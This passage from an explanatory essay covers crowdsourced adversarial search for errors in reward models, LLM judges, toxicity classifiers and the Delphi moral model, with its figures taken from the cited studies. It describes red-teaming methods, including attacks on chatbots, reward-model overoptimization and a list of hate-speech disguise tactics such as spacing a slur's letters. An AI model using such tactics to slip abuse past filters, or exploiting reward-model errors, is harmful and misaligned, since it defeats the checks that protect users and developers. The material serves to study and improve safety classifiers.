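# Using crowds to find errors in models of human judgement and preference

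## Models that predict human judgement, and how people are set to find their errors

A judgement model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge a text, such as whether they would find a comment offensive or which of two answers to a question they would prefer. Companies use such models where asking people every time would cost too much or take too long, for instance to filter posts or score a chatbot's drafts during training. The predictions can be wrong, and the developers often don't know for which texts.

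One way to find a model's errors is to ask many people to look for texts on which its verdict differs from the human verdict. The model is then trained on those texts. Researchers in language processing call the wider practice dynamic adversarial data collection. The preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) says the practice can be used to assess how good current models really are and to produce training data that targets their weaknesses.

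### Three kinds of judgement model

The simplest model of human judgement is a classifier trained on human labels. People label a few thousand comments as offensive or acceptable, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs roughly match the labels. The model then gives any new comment a probability of being offensive, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which comments are rejected. With the threshold at 0.5, a comment that gets 0.3 goes through. If people would have called that comment offensive, it is a false negative, a bad input that the model passes as acceptable.

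A reward model gives a response a score, which developers use to train or select the outputs of another model. It usually learns from comparisons: a person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. The developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number for the whole response, and fits that number to the comparisons. The fitting relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the two responses have scores r_A and r_B, then

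P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers A. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this prediction, since only the difference enters the formula. Five raters (the people who give the human verdict, ideally not the ones who wrote the example) then read both responses, and all five choose B. If each had a 31% chance of choosing B, independently of the others, this would happen about 3 times in 1,000, so the model's prediction is almost certainly an error. One rater choosing B would have been very weak evidence of an error, because the model predicts that nearly a third of the time. A unanimous verdict is also an easy case.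 Raters often split, and then somebody has to decide whether there is an error at all.

Training on the example reduces a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The raters chose B, so the penalty is 1.17; it would have been 0.37 if they had chosen A. The training step therefore raises B's score relative to A's, and should ideally do the same for similar pairs.

The last kind, the language-model judge, may need no special training. A general language model is given written instructions to rate or compare texts in place of a human rater. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, which ask for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. They also tell the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers, presumably out of concern that these could affect the verdict. A judge can also give a numerical score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*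 (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that derive the score from the probability the model assigns to the word standing for its answer. Lambert reports that many developers now use judges instead of reward models to create preference data, although judges tend to score lower than reward models on the tests built to compare them.

### Why a good average can hide errors that matter

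Developers normally test a judgement model on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. The result is an average, so rare inputs have little effect on it. If 1 comment in 1,000 contains a certain kind of veiled threat and the classifier passes every one of them, its accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point. In a test set of 2,000 comments, that is about two mistakes, which are easy to miss. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that the ways a learned model fails may not show up in its held-out error.

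How much this matters depends on what the model is for. If a filter reads ordinary comments, only one in a thousand will be a veiled threat, at least until people learn that veiled threats get through. The problem is worse for a reward model, because an optimiser, the procedure that trains or selects outputs to score highly, pushes outputs towards whatever the reward model overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a chatbot has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it partly responds to an irrelevant feature that the third response has a lot of. The reward model looks decent on the chatbot's ordinary output, where the correlation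 between score and true acceptability is about 0.88, even though it gives the worst response the highest score.

The simplest optimiser, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In this example, the average acceptability is 0.74 with one draw. It rises to 0.84 with four draws, because the first response is usually chosen. With 100 draws it falls to 0.47, because the rare third response appears among the draws 87% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears.

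Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in real language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which (less a tenth kept for testing) they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a chatbot against the proxies, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and watched the gold score. It went up and then came down. For best-of-n the curve fitted

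R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d grows with the distance between the selected outputs and the chatbot's original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. They settled on this form using up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still held.

Gao and colleagues also worked out that if a proxy differed from the gold model only by independent, well-behaved random noise, the gold score should keep climbing, but more slowly than the proxy score. If the gold score falls, either the noise was of some other sort or the errors were systematic, and systematic errors are the kind a person could hope to find. Another of their results weakens the worry about averages. They had guessed that two reward models with equal loss on held-out data would hold up equally well under optimisation, and they found what they call weak evidence for it. If that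 holds, the average loss is informative, at least for ranking reward models that learned from the same sort of data, though it doesn't show which inputs a model gets wrong. The gold model is also itself a model, so the experiment measures how far two models drift apart and doesn't directly measure human judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough and that the final system needs checking with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts.

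### The search cycle

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the full search in *Adversarial NLI*. Their model classified a sentence as definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither, given a short passage. This task involves reading comprehension more than preference, but the procedure carries over to judgement models with little change.

A searcher, who tries to make the model fail, receives a passage and a target label and writes a sentence to fit them. The searcher immediately sees the probability the model gives each label. If the model gets the label right, the searcher rewrites the sentence and tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Once the model gets it wrong, two other people label the sentence without the searcher's input. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie, and if the labels still can't be reconciled, the example is discarded.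 The researchers then retrain the model on the old and new data together, and searchers use the retrained model in the next round.

One passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged ones. The searcher wrote that melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat, which is false, but the model accepted the statement as correct. Of the first two checkers, one agreed with the searcher and the other chose "neither", so a third had to confirm the error.

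The checkers confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors. Over all three rounds, the model disagreed with the searcher's target label on 18.5% of examples, and the checkers confirmed an error on 9.5%. A searcher paid merely for fooling the model could earn the money by writing an ambiguous example or giving it the wrong label, so the scheme in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) pays its bonus only when an example both fools the model and passes the later check.

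The reason for repeating the cycle comes from an argument by Gilmer and colleagues about whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Any attack method fixed in advance, without reference to the model, amounts to a distribution of inputs. The defender can sample from that distribution and train on the samples to do better against that method. An attacker who can see the new model and adapt to it is harder to defend against. A model that handles the last round's examples may therefore still fail on those found in the next, and the only way to find out is to search again.

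In Adversarial NLI, the rate of confirmed errors fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and searchers' average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The effect of adversarial training (retraining on examples found by attack) can't be separated from that of other changes, because Nie and colleagues also switched to a stronger type of model between those rounds and gave it other new training data. In the third round the rate rose slightly, to 8.6%, because they had added news, fiction and other kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages alone it kept falling, to 6.9%.

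These percentages depend on the searchers' skill and on which model they faced, so they don't estimate how often the model errs in normal use, when nobody is searching for failures. In a talk at the 2022 workshop, Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University, also argued that examples collected this way cannot serve as a fixed benchmark for future models, because the search skews which phenomena appear in the set and can lower the ranking of models that resemble the one attacked. He was happy with the method as a source of training data.

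### When the raters decide what the right answer is

An adversarial example, for a judgement model, is an input found by deliberate search on which the model's verdict differs from the raters'. The term is probably most familiar from work on images, where an attacker changes the pixels of a correctly classified photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the model gives it a different label. Gilmer and colleagues trace the interest in such small changes to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and others, but prefer a broader definition from Goodfellow and others, under which any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake counts.

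Making only a small change to an image is convenient because the correct label is already known. If the original shows a cat and nobody can see the alteration, the altered image shows a cat too. Even *SCOOTER* (2025), which defines its "unrestricted" adversarial images by the labels that human annotators assign, starts from a reference image with one correct label and requires the change to be imperceptible.

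Even a small edit to a text can change how people judge it. Deleting the word "not", for example, can turn a reassurance into a threat. A searcher who writes a text from scratch has no original label to rely on at all. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem for images. It proposes a contest in which attackers can submit any picture to a model that tells birds from bicycles, and people label every submission. An attack succeeds only if all the human judges agree that the picture is unambiguously one of the two and the model confidently gives the other. The contest uses birds and bicycles because people can reliably label an arbitrary picture for these categories. People cannot settle offensiveness or helpfulness as reliably, so requiring unanimity would exclude many of the texts on which a judgement model most needs testing.

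### Direct and indirect attack

In a direct attack, searchers try to write text that the judgement model scores wrongly. They see the model's score for each attempt and keep revising until they think the score is wrong. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) used this method on a classifier of offensive language, and so did the contractors who looked for injuries that a classifier of story text had missed.

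In an indirect attack, searchers talk to a chatbot and try to make it misbehave, as people did with DeepMind's Sparrow. Raters label the chatbot's replies, and the labelled failures become training data for a reward model or classifier. The searchers don't need to see that model's predictions.

Finding a chatbot's failures does not by itself show where a reward model is wrong. Suppose a searcher gets a chatbot to insult its user. If the reward model already gives the insult a very low score, the searcher has found no error in it, and training on the example may add little. If the reward model prefers the insult to a polite reply, that is a real error, but the searcher had no way of knowing and couldn't search further in that direction. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to run the reward model on the collected replies and compare its scores with the raters' labels. A chatbot trained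 with that same reward model will tend to produce replies the model overrates, so its failures are somewhat more likely to reveal the reward model's errors. Even then, the searcher only reaches the replies that this chatbot happens to give.

Indirect attack has been the more natural choice in practice, because the chatbot is what the public can use. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that finished language models were heavily scrutinized, including at public events where people tried to break them, while developers had rarely released or rigorously evaluated the reward models behind them. That has partly changed. Lambert's 2026 book lists well over a dozen benchmarks for reward models, starting with RewardBench. But a benchmark is a fixed set of examples, so it doesn't test a model against a person who can read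 its scores and try again.

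## Content classifiers: bounties for errors and repeated rounds of attack

Advertisers usually don't want their names to appear next to racist abuse. A firm that places advertisements can run a classifier over web pages and keep the ads off any page with a high "hate score". But if the classifier passes a hateful page, the firm may never find out. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described a scheme that paid members of the public to find such pages. They tried it on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, with data and advice from the company AdSafe Media.

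### A bounty for confident errors

Missed credit-card fraud is easier to find, because the customer eventually complains about the charge. Somebody has to search for misclassified web pages, and searching at random is slow. Attenberg and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. About 20 of every 20,000 random pages are hateful, and the classifier misses one of them. A person who checks all 20,000 pages to find it also finds about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier flagged by mistake.

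The usual remedy in machine learning is uncertainty sampling, asking people to label the cases where the model is least certain, such as pages with a hate score near 0.5. Errors are common there, and the labels help to place the boundary between the two classes. Attenberg and colleagues call these errors "known unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, because the doubt is visible from the score. They use "unknown unknown" for an input on which the model is confident and wrong.

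Uncertainty sampling misses unknown unknowns because it skips the cases where the model is confident. Suppose the training data contains many racist pages but none that express hatred of dwarves, a real kind of hate speech that Attenberg and colleagues mention. Such a page may share few words with the hateful pages in the training data, so the classifier might score it 0.02. The page then goes to the back of the queue for human labels. People label the pages scored near 0.5 and the developers retrain the model, but the new data probably doesn't raise the page's score. This can go on for many cycles without anybody looking at the page.

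Workers can search for a classifier's errors directly, but the payment has to make that worth doing, and the researchers needed several attempts to get it right. They first paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 1 cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Separately recruited people decided the right answers, which took from a few minutes to a few hours, so the workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's output immediately, but this caused other problems. Workers sent harmless pages that the classifier flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages that it passed. Some sent random addresses and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong.

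The researchers therefore split the task in two. A worker looked either for offensive pages that the classifier passed or for harmless pages that it flagged, and the system could immediately reject a page of the wrong sort. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A worker got the full 50 cents only if the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer was close to 100%, and proportionally less at, say, 75%. With a flat bonus, workers earn most by submitting borderline pages, where errors are common and pay as much as serious misses. The scaled bonus makes it worth taking longer to find a hateful page that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. Workers also got a small payment for a page that the classifier judged correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page with a score of 0.6.

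For comparison, student interns checked a stratified sample of pages. Stratified sampling divides the range of scores into equal bins and draws the same number of pages from each, so the sample contains more errors than a plain random one. The students found errors on 16% of the pages for the adult-content classifier and 9% for the hate-speech classifier. Among the pages workers submitted for the bounty, the rates were just over 25% and 27%.

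The errors also differed in severity. The classifier was fully confident that the page was benign in about a quarter of the errors the workers found, while most of the errors the students found were near the decision boundary. Stratified sampling does include pages that the classifier confidently scores as benign. But with ten bins, for example, only a tenth of the sampled pages would come from the lowest-scoring bin, and nearly all the pages in that bin really are harmless.

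The difference in severity is better evidence for the bounty than the difference in error rates. The rates are errors per page checked, and a page from a random sample takes no effort to find, whereas a worker may have looked at dozens of pages before submitting one. Workers could also see how the classifier had labelled a page before deciding whether to submit it. Attenberg and colleagues point out that the students would have found more errors if the sample had included more low-confidence pages, but then an even smaller share would have been high-confidence errors.

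The researchers left open how best to retrain the classifiers on the results. Filling the training data with a model's worst mistakes can ruin the model if the mistakes are oddities, much as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from the rest. To find out whether the errors from the bounty were oddities, the researchers trained a new model on them to tell the missed offensive pages from the wrongly flagged harmless ones. It did well on errors held back from its training, which suggests that the errors had something in common. A model trained on the students' pages did less well on the same task, and neither model did well on the other's pages.

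Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the workers had found whole areas that the classifier got wrong. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if a worker found one profitable kind of page and submitted twenty of them. Annotators in a hate-speech project nine years later did something similar, entering the same sentence repeatedly and changing only the name of the group.

A longer journal version appeared in 2015. Provost's (2017) lecture slides, *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, give the payment rule as one dollar for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent if the classifier already had the right answer. The rule also requires another person to classify the page correctly. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described a similar search for errors in a system that detects misconduct in financial institutions, in which financial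 analysts made up cases of misconduct that nobody had caught yet.

In all these schemes, the searchers have to guess where the model is wrong. To guide the search, *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) proposed showing workers simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. The workers then try to think of examples that fit a rule but for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

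### Three rounds against a classifier of offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, researchers at Facebook AI Research and Virginia Tech had crowdworkers search for a classifier's errors, retrained it on those errors, and then had workers search again. They trained the first classifier on more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of them toxic. Workers had to write a message that this classifier marked as safe but that they themselves considered offensive, meaning it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They had two tries at each point and could score up to five points in a session, but the points had no cash value. Half the time, workers were also given a topic to write about, such as Gouda cheese or bowling, which kept the messages varied.

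Each round produced 1,000 offensive messages. The researchers mixed them with small talk, nine safe lines to each offensive message, and trained a new classifier on this mixture, the Wikipedia comments and the data from any earlier rounds. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. Workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

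The researchers also asked workers to write 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier, and trained a second series of models on those messages. This series shows the effect of adding the same amount of data without the attacks.

The results are F1 scores for the offensive class. F1 combines recall (R), the share of offensive messages that the classifier catches, with precision (P), the share of flagged messages that really are offensive. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), so a model that does badly on either gets a low score. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models scored as follows:

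| Test set | Original classifier | After 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | After three rounds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Messages written with no classifier to beat | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Adversarial messages, third round only | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The zeros follow from the design, because a message entered the adversarial test set only if the original classifier had let it through. Almost any other model would score above zero, so comparing the first and last columns exaggerates the gain. The middle column is a fairer baseline, and the gap is still large. Of the 100 offensive messages in the third round's test set, the model trained on ordinary messages caught 8 and the adversarially trained model caught 50.

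Some of the errors the workers found seem to have been specific to the model they were attacking. The classifier from the end of the first round caught 22 of those 100 messages. Its successor, which had more training data, missed all 100, but only because the workers had been trying to get past that model.

Adversarial training also made the classifier flag more harmless comments. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%, meaning that 29 of every 100 flagged comments were acceptable, up from 15. The model trained on ordinary offensive messages had a precision of 82%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the drop. A more likely cause is that workers looked only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, not for harmless ones that it flagged. The new safe examples were all friendly small talk, so the model was trained on few harmless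 messages that look offensive.

The researchers then moved the search into conversations. Workers saw part of a chat between two people and had to add an offensive reply. Their average score went back up to 2.89, although they now faced the model with all three rounds of training. In one chat, a person said they loved to read, and the worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count". The reply is an insult only to someone who has seen the previous line, and the classifier had been trained on single messages. Training on 3,000 such replies helped more when the model also received the conversation. The best model that did so reached an F1 of 66.4, while the same kind of model reached 59.0 when it received only the reply.

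### Trained annotators and label-flipping variants

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) replaced the open crowd with twenty annotators whom they trained. The annotators earned £16 an hour, and two experts on online hate supervised their work. They kept the team small partly to protect the annotators, who spent their days reading and writing abuse. More than half of the annotators had been targets of online abuse.

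Over four rounds, from September 2020 to January 2021, the annotators wrote 41,255 entries, some hateful and some harmless, and tried to get the model to misjudge both kinds. Hate meant abuse aimed at a group for a characteristic such as religion, gender or ethnic origin. An insult to one person counted as hate only if it attacked the person's group.

The first model was trained on eleven existing datasets with nearly 470,000 entries in total. In the first round, annotators could try to fool the model in any way, and they saw how it classified each attempt. A second annotator checked every entry, and an expert decided the case if the second annotator objected. The experts discarded 385 entries.

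From the second round on, half of the entries were variants of existing ones. Annotators changed as little as possible to flip the correct label. For example, they might change the target of an attack from a religious group to the local council, or add a "not" that turned an accusation into a denial. They wrote these variants without seeing the model's prediction.

The variants are meant to break misleading associations. If the word "Muslims" appears mostly in hateful training texts, a model can score well by relying on that word alone. This fails when a hateful text is paired with a harmless one that uses nearly the same words, so the model has to learn from the differences between them. The variants should therefore help reduce the false alarms that increased in the Facebook project.

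The instructions changed in every round. For the second round, Vidgen and colleagues drew on earlier research to list ten ways of disguising hate and twelve kinds of harmless text that resemble it. The disguises include putting spaces between the letters of a slur and building a hateful sentence around the word "love". The harmless kinds include a complaint about a black cat and quoting abuse to condemn it. In the third round, annotators had to start from hateful material on real websites and alter it substantially. In the fourth, each annotator also focused on one group.

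The share of entries that fooled the model fell in the first three rounds and then levelled off:

| Round | All entries | Hateful entries that the model passed | Harmless entries that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(The running text of *Learning from the Worst* has the last two columns the other way round, but only this order fits the total for the first round.)

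Between the second and third rounds, all of the models' improvement came from harmless entries, while hateful entries fooled them more often. One reason is that the annotators wrote more animosity, Vidgen and colleagues' term for implicit or subtle abuse. Animosity rose from 15% of hateful entries in the second round to 29% in the fourth, and it fooled the models 46% of the time on average, compared with 18% for threats. But most hateful entries were open insults and attacks on a group, and these fooled the models at about the same rate in the second, third and fourth rounds (28.7%, 29.2% and 26.9%).

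Subtle abuse is also harder for people to agree on. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement among the checkers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. For the original entries, alpha fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. Attenberg and colleagues had assumed, for simplicity, that nobody would dispute the right answer once they knew it. That assumption no longer held in the later rounds of the hate-speech project, and reasonable people would probably disagree about some of the entries that "fooled" the model.

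Ten thousand new entries can easily have little effect on retraining alongside 470,000 old ones, so Vidgen and colleagues tried repeating the new data different numbers of times. The best settings were five copies of the first round's data, a hundred of the second's and one of the third's. The model attacked in the third round scored only about 2 points higher on that round's test set than a version trained without repeats.

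Vidgen and colleagues also found that the model had partly learned the habits of particular writers. After the second round, it did well on a random split of the data but substantially worse on entries from annotators whose work it had not trained on. Some annotators had used templates, entering one sentence many times with only the group's name changed, partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness while it lasted. The researchers banned templates and took about half of each later test set from annotators who did not appear in the training data.

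On the fourth round's test set, the original model had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 60.9, and the final model had 76.0. Most of that gain seems to come from the second round, since a model trained only on that round's roughly 8,000 entries scored 74.9. The second round was the first with variants and the only one with the lists of tactics, so it's hard to tell whether the variants, the lists, or the attack itself helped.

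Vidgen and colleagues also ran the models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases for known weaknesses of hate-speech classifiers. Accuracy rose from 60% for the original model to 95% for the final one. The model retrained after the first round had the same problem as the Facebook classifier. It caught 91% of the hateful cases but got only 67% of the harmless ones right, worse than the original model. The final model got 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones right. HateCheck is not a fully independent test. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that the lists of tactics target many of the same weaknesses, and two members of the team had also worked on HateCheck.

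### Why searchers succeed less often in later rounds

In both projects the searchers moved from obvious abuse to less obvious abuse. In the Facebook project, most of this shift happened as soon as workers had a classifier to beat. Without one, 18% of the offensive messages contained a word from a list of common obscenities, compared with 2.6% in the first round of attack and 1.2% in the third. The original classifier evidently caught swear words well enough that workers mostly stopped using them. The use of "not" grew more gradually, from 2.8% of messages with no classifier to 5.8% in the first round and 9.8% in the third.

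The researchers also had people compare 100 first-round attacks with 100 ordinary offensive messages, without telling them which were which. The attacks contained more figurative language (19% versus 11%) and more often required outside knowledge (14% versus 8%), such as knowing that eating cats offends people in many cultures. Bullying made up 60% of the ordinary messages but only 28% of the attacks.

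The annotators in the hate-speech project also moved towards subtler abuse, but partly because they had been instructed to. Vidgen and colleagues had banned templates, given the annotators tactics and sent them to real websites, so the change wasn't simply a response to the model.

The same difficulty affects the falling success rate. Vidgen and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the models became harder to trick, and think it may even understate the improvement, because the annotators were getting more skilled. But skill was not the only thing that changed. Ten of the twenty annotators joined only for the last four weeks, and the published rates appear to include the variants, which nobody had revised in response to the model's verdict. Variants would presumably fool a model less often than entries that a person had kept adjusting until they worked.

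An unchanged model can help to separate the causes. If it misclassifies later texts at a different rate from earlier ones, the texts must have changed. Both projects published enough figures to check this roughly.

In the Facebook project, the original classifier also received every message in the later rounds. It passed 74% of the workers' messages in the first round, 76% in the second and 83% in the third. The workers therefore got no worse at getting past it, so their scores most likely fell because of retraining. The rule that a message had to get past two classifiers made almost no difference, since fewer than 1% of messages got past the newer classifier but not the older one. Another possible explanation is that workers drifted towards milder messages, which the original classifier would also have passed more often. The labels can't rule this out, because workers labelled their own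 messages.

The same check on the hate-speech project gives a different result. The original model misjudged 55% of the entries in the first round. Its macro F1 of 60.9 on the fourth round's test set corresponds to an error rate of very roughly 39%, so the later entries were easier for it. The final model misjudged 28% of the entries in the fourth round. By this estimate, more than half of the fall from 55% to 28% came from changes in the texts and the rest from better models. That probably understates the models' progress, because annotators wrote the first round's entries to fool the original model and the fourth round's to fool the final one.

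As with Adversarial NLI, even if retraining accounts for all of a fall in how often people fool the model, the fall doesn't show how many errors are left. In the Facebook project, moving to conversations was enough to raise the workers' scores again. In the hate-speech project, over a quarter of the entries still fooled the model after three retrainings, and the rate had almost stopped falling. The third round's model scored 74.8 on the last test set and the final model scored 76.0. This difference is hardly larger than the variation between training runs, so the last retraining probably didn't improve the model much.

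## Delphi: the public tests a model of moral judgement

On 14 October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put a model called Delphi on a public website as a research demo. Anyone could describe an act and read the model's prediction of how people would judge it morally. In the projects on web pages and hate speech, researchers had recruited people to search for errors and told them what to look for. Visitors to the Delphi site received no pay and no instructions for finding errors, but they found many, and Delphi's researchers later retrained the model on a selection of their queries.

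### Training data and accuracy

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, took a language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements. Most of the examples came from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, for which crowdworkers read short accounts of everyday situations and wrote rules of thumb, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". The accounts came from sources such as an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Three smaller datasets added short moral stories, clear-cut cases of right and wrong, and social media posts labelled for offensiveness.

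The 1.7 million examples come from a much smaller number of separate human judgements. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb, and the researchers made roughly five training examples from each. They rephrased acts as questions, added the original situation as context, and reversed some rules so that Delphi would learn to disagree with them. These variants account for about 1.45 million of the examples.

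Delphi's output has two parts, a label and a short phrase. The label is positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual). For "mowing the lawn late at night" the phrase is "it's rude", but it changes to "it's okay" if the query adds that you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi also takes statements such as "women cannot be scientists" and predicts whether society in general would agree.

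The researchers' main accuracy figure, 92.8%, appears to be the average of two evaluations in which crowdworkers judged whether the phrases Delphi gave as verdicts were plausible. They accepted 91.2% of its verdicts on acts and 94.3% of its verdicts on statements. Finding a verdict plausible is a looser test than giving the same verdict independently. When the researchers compared Delphi's three-way labels for acts with the labels in the data, 80.4% matched. Merging "positive" with "discretionary" raised this to 93.5%, so about two-thirds of the mismatches were over whether an act was good or merely allowed. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 40.6% with three labels and 66.1% with two.

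All these examples came from the same datasets as the training data. The researchers also wrote 259 new situations, many with added context, and Delphi's accuracy on them was 88.7%. GPT-3, a general language model they used for comparison, reached 75.4% at best.

### What visitors found

The site drew 3 million unique queries in a few weeks, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, and the total later passed four million. GeekWire put Delphi's agreement with human norms at 92.1% in the lab and a little over 80% on the public's queries, which would mean the error rate more than doubled. But some visitors were trying to provoke bad answers, so the second figure doesn't measure agreement in ordinary use.

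Small changes of wording could change the verdict. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reported that Delphi classified "becoming a robot" as bad and "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. This looks like an error, but only raters' verdicts on both phrases could confirm it.

Other errors came from added details. Context should often change a moral verdict, and Delphi handled many such cases well. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. But its verdicts also shifted for reasons that don't excuse the act. The researchers had noticed some of these errors themselves. In a passage that Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes, they wrote that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts and that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.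 They later gave "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a query that leads Delphi to make mistakes that people rarely make.

Delphi also gave odd answers about sums of money. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists its verdicts on buying Christmas presents for one's children. Spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. Perhaps Delphi had learned that buying presents is fine unless the sum is absurd, but had learned little about what the sums in between could buy.

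The errors that attracted most attention were racist and sexist verdicts. Visitors could easily get them, and examples spread on social media. Within days the institute added a disclaimer to the site, followed by terms and conditions with three boxes to tick.

### Retraining on the public's queries

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe using some of the queries to train a revised model, Delphi+. They selected 78,131 queries, about 2% of the total. Around 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other social identities, such as religion and nationality. The researchers used keywords to find the queries on gender and race. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 question–answer pairs, which the researchers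 added to the original training data.

Delphi+ probably learned from a mixture of corrected errors and confirmed answers, although the researchers describe these queries as ones that Delphi got wrong. A keyword search would also have picked up queries that Delphi got right, and the annotators had to correct only the answers they disagreed with. Seeing Delphi's answer may also have made them more likely to accept a doubtful one.

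To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights, so they counted any disagreement from the model as an error. They repeated the test with "should have" in place of "have".

| Measure | Delphi | Delphi+ |
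|---|---|---|
| Errors on "have the right" statements | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Errors on "should have the right" statements | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on the original data, three labels | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy on the original data, two labels | 93.5% | 93.4% |

In the first row, the number of errors falls from about 105 to about 57. Retraining barely reduced performance on the original data, whereas Facebook's offensive-language classifier lost much of its precision after three rounds of attack. But the comparison doesn't show that the visitors' choice of queries mattered. Delphi+ had about 200,000 extra examples, mostly on the topics of the test, and examples on those topics from hired writers might have worked as well.

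It's also unclear how many of the original 105 were errors of prediction. Delphi did worst on poor and homeless people and on people from places such as North Korea. A statement that North Koreans have a certain right can be false as a description of their lives, even if nearly everyone thinks they should have it. Adding "should" removed more of the errors than retraining did, which suggests that many came from this ambiguity. The test measures agreement with the Universal Declaration, and no raters judged the statements.

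The researchers built a test set from other demo queries, choosing morally charged ones that were difficult for Delphi. They asked five annotators about each query and took the majority verdict, reporting split cases separately. They then tested a system that combines Delphi with explicit rules such as "do not kill". The system breaks a query into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole query. It adds the verdicts that follow from the rules, drops verdicts that conflict with the rest, and takes the majority of those that remain. Its verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" is negative.

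This system was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on the difficult queries and 2.0 points less accurate on the original data. As with Facebook's adversarial test set, part of the gain may come from choosing queries that were difficult for the original model.

### The objection to averaging moral verdicts

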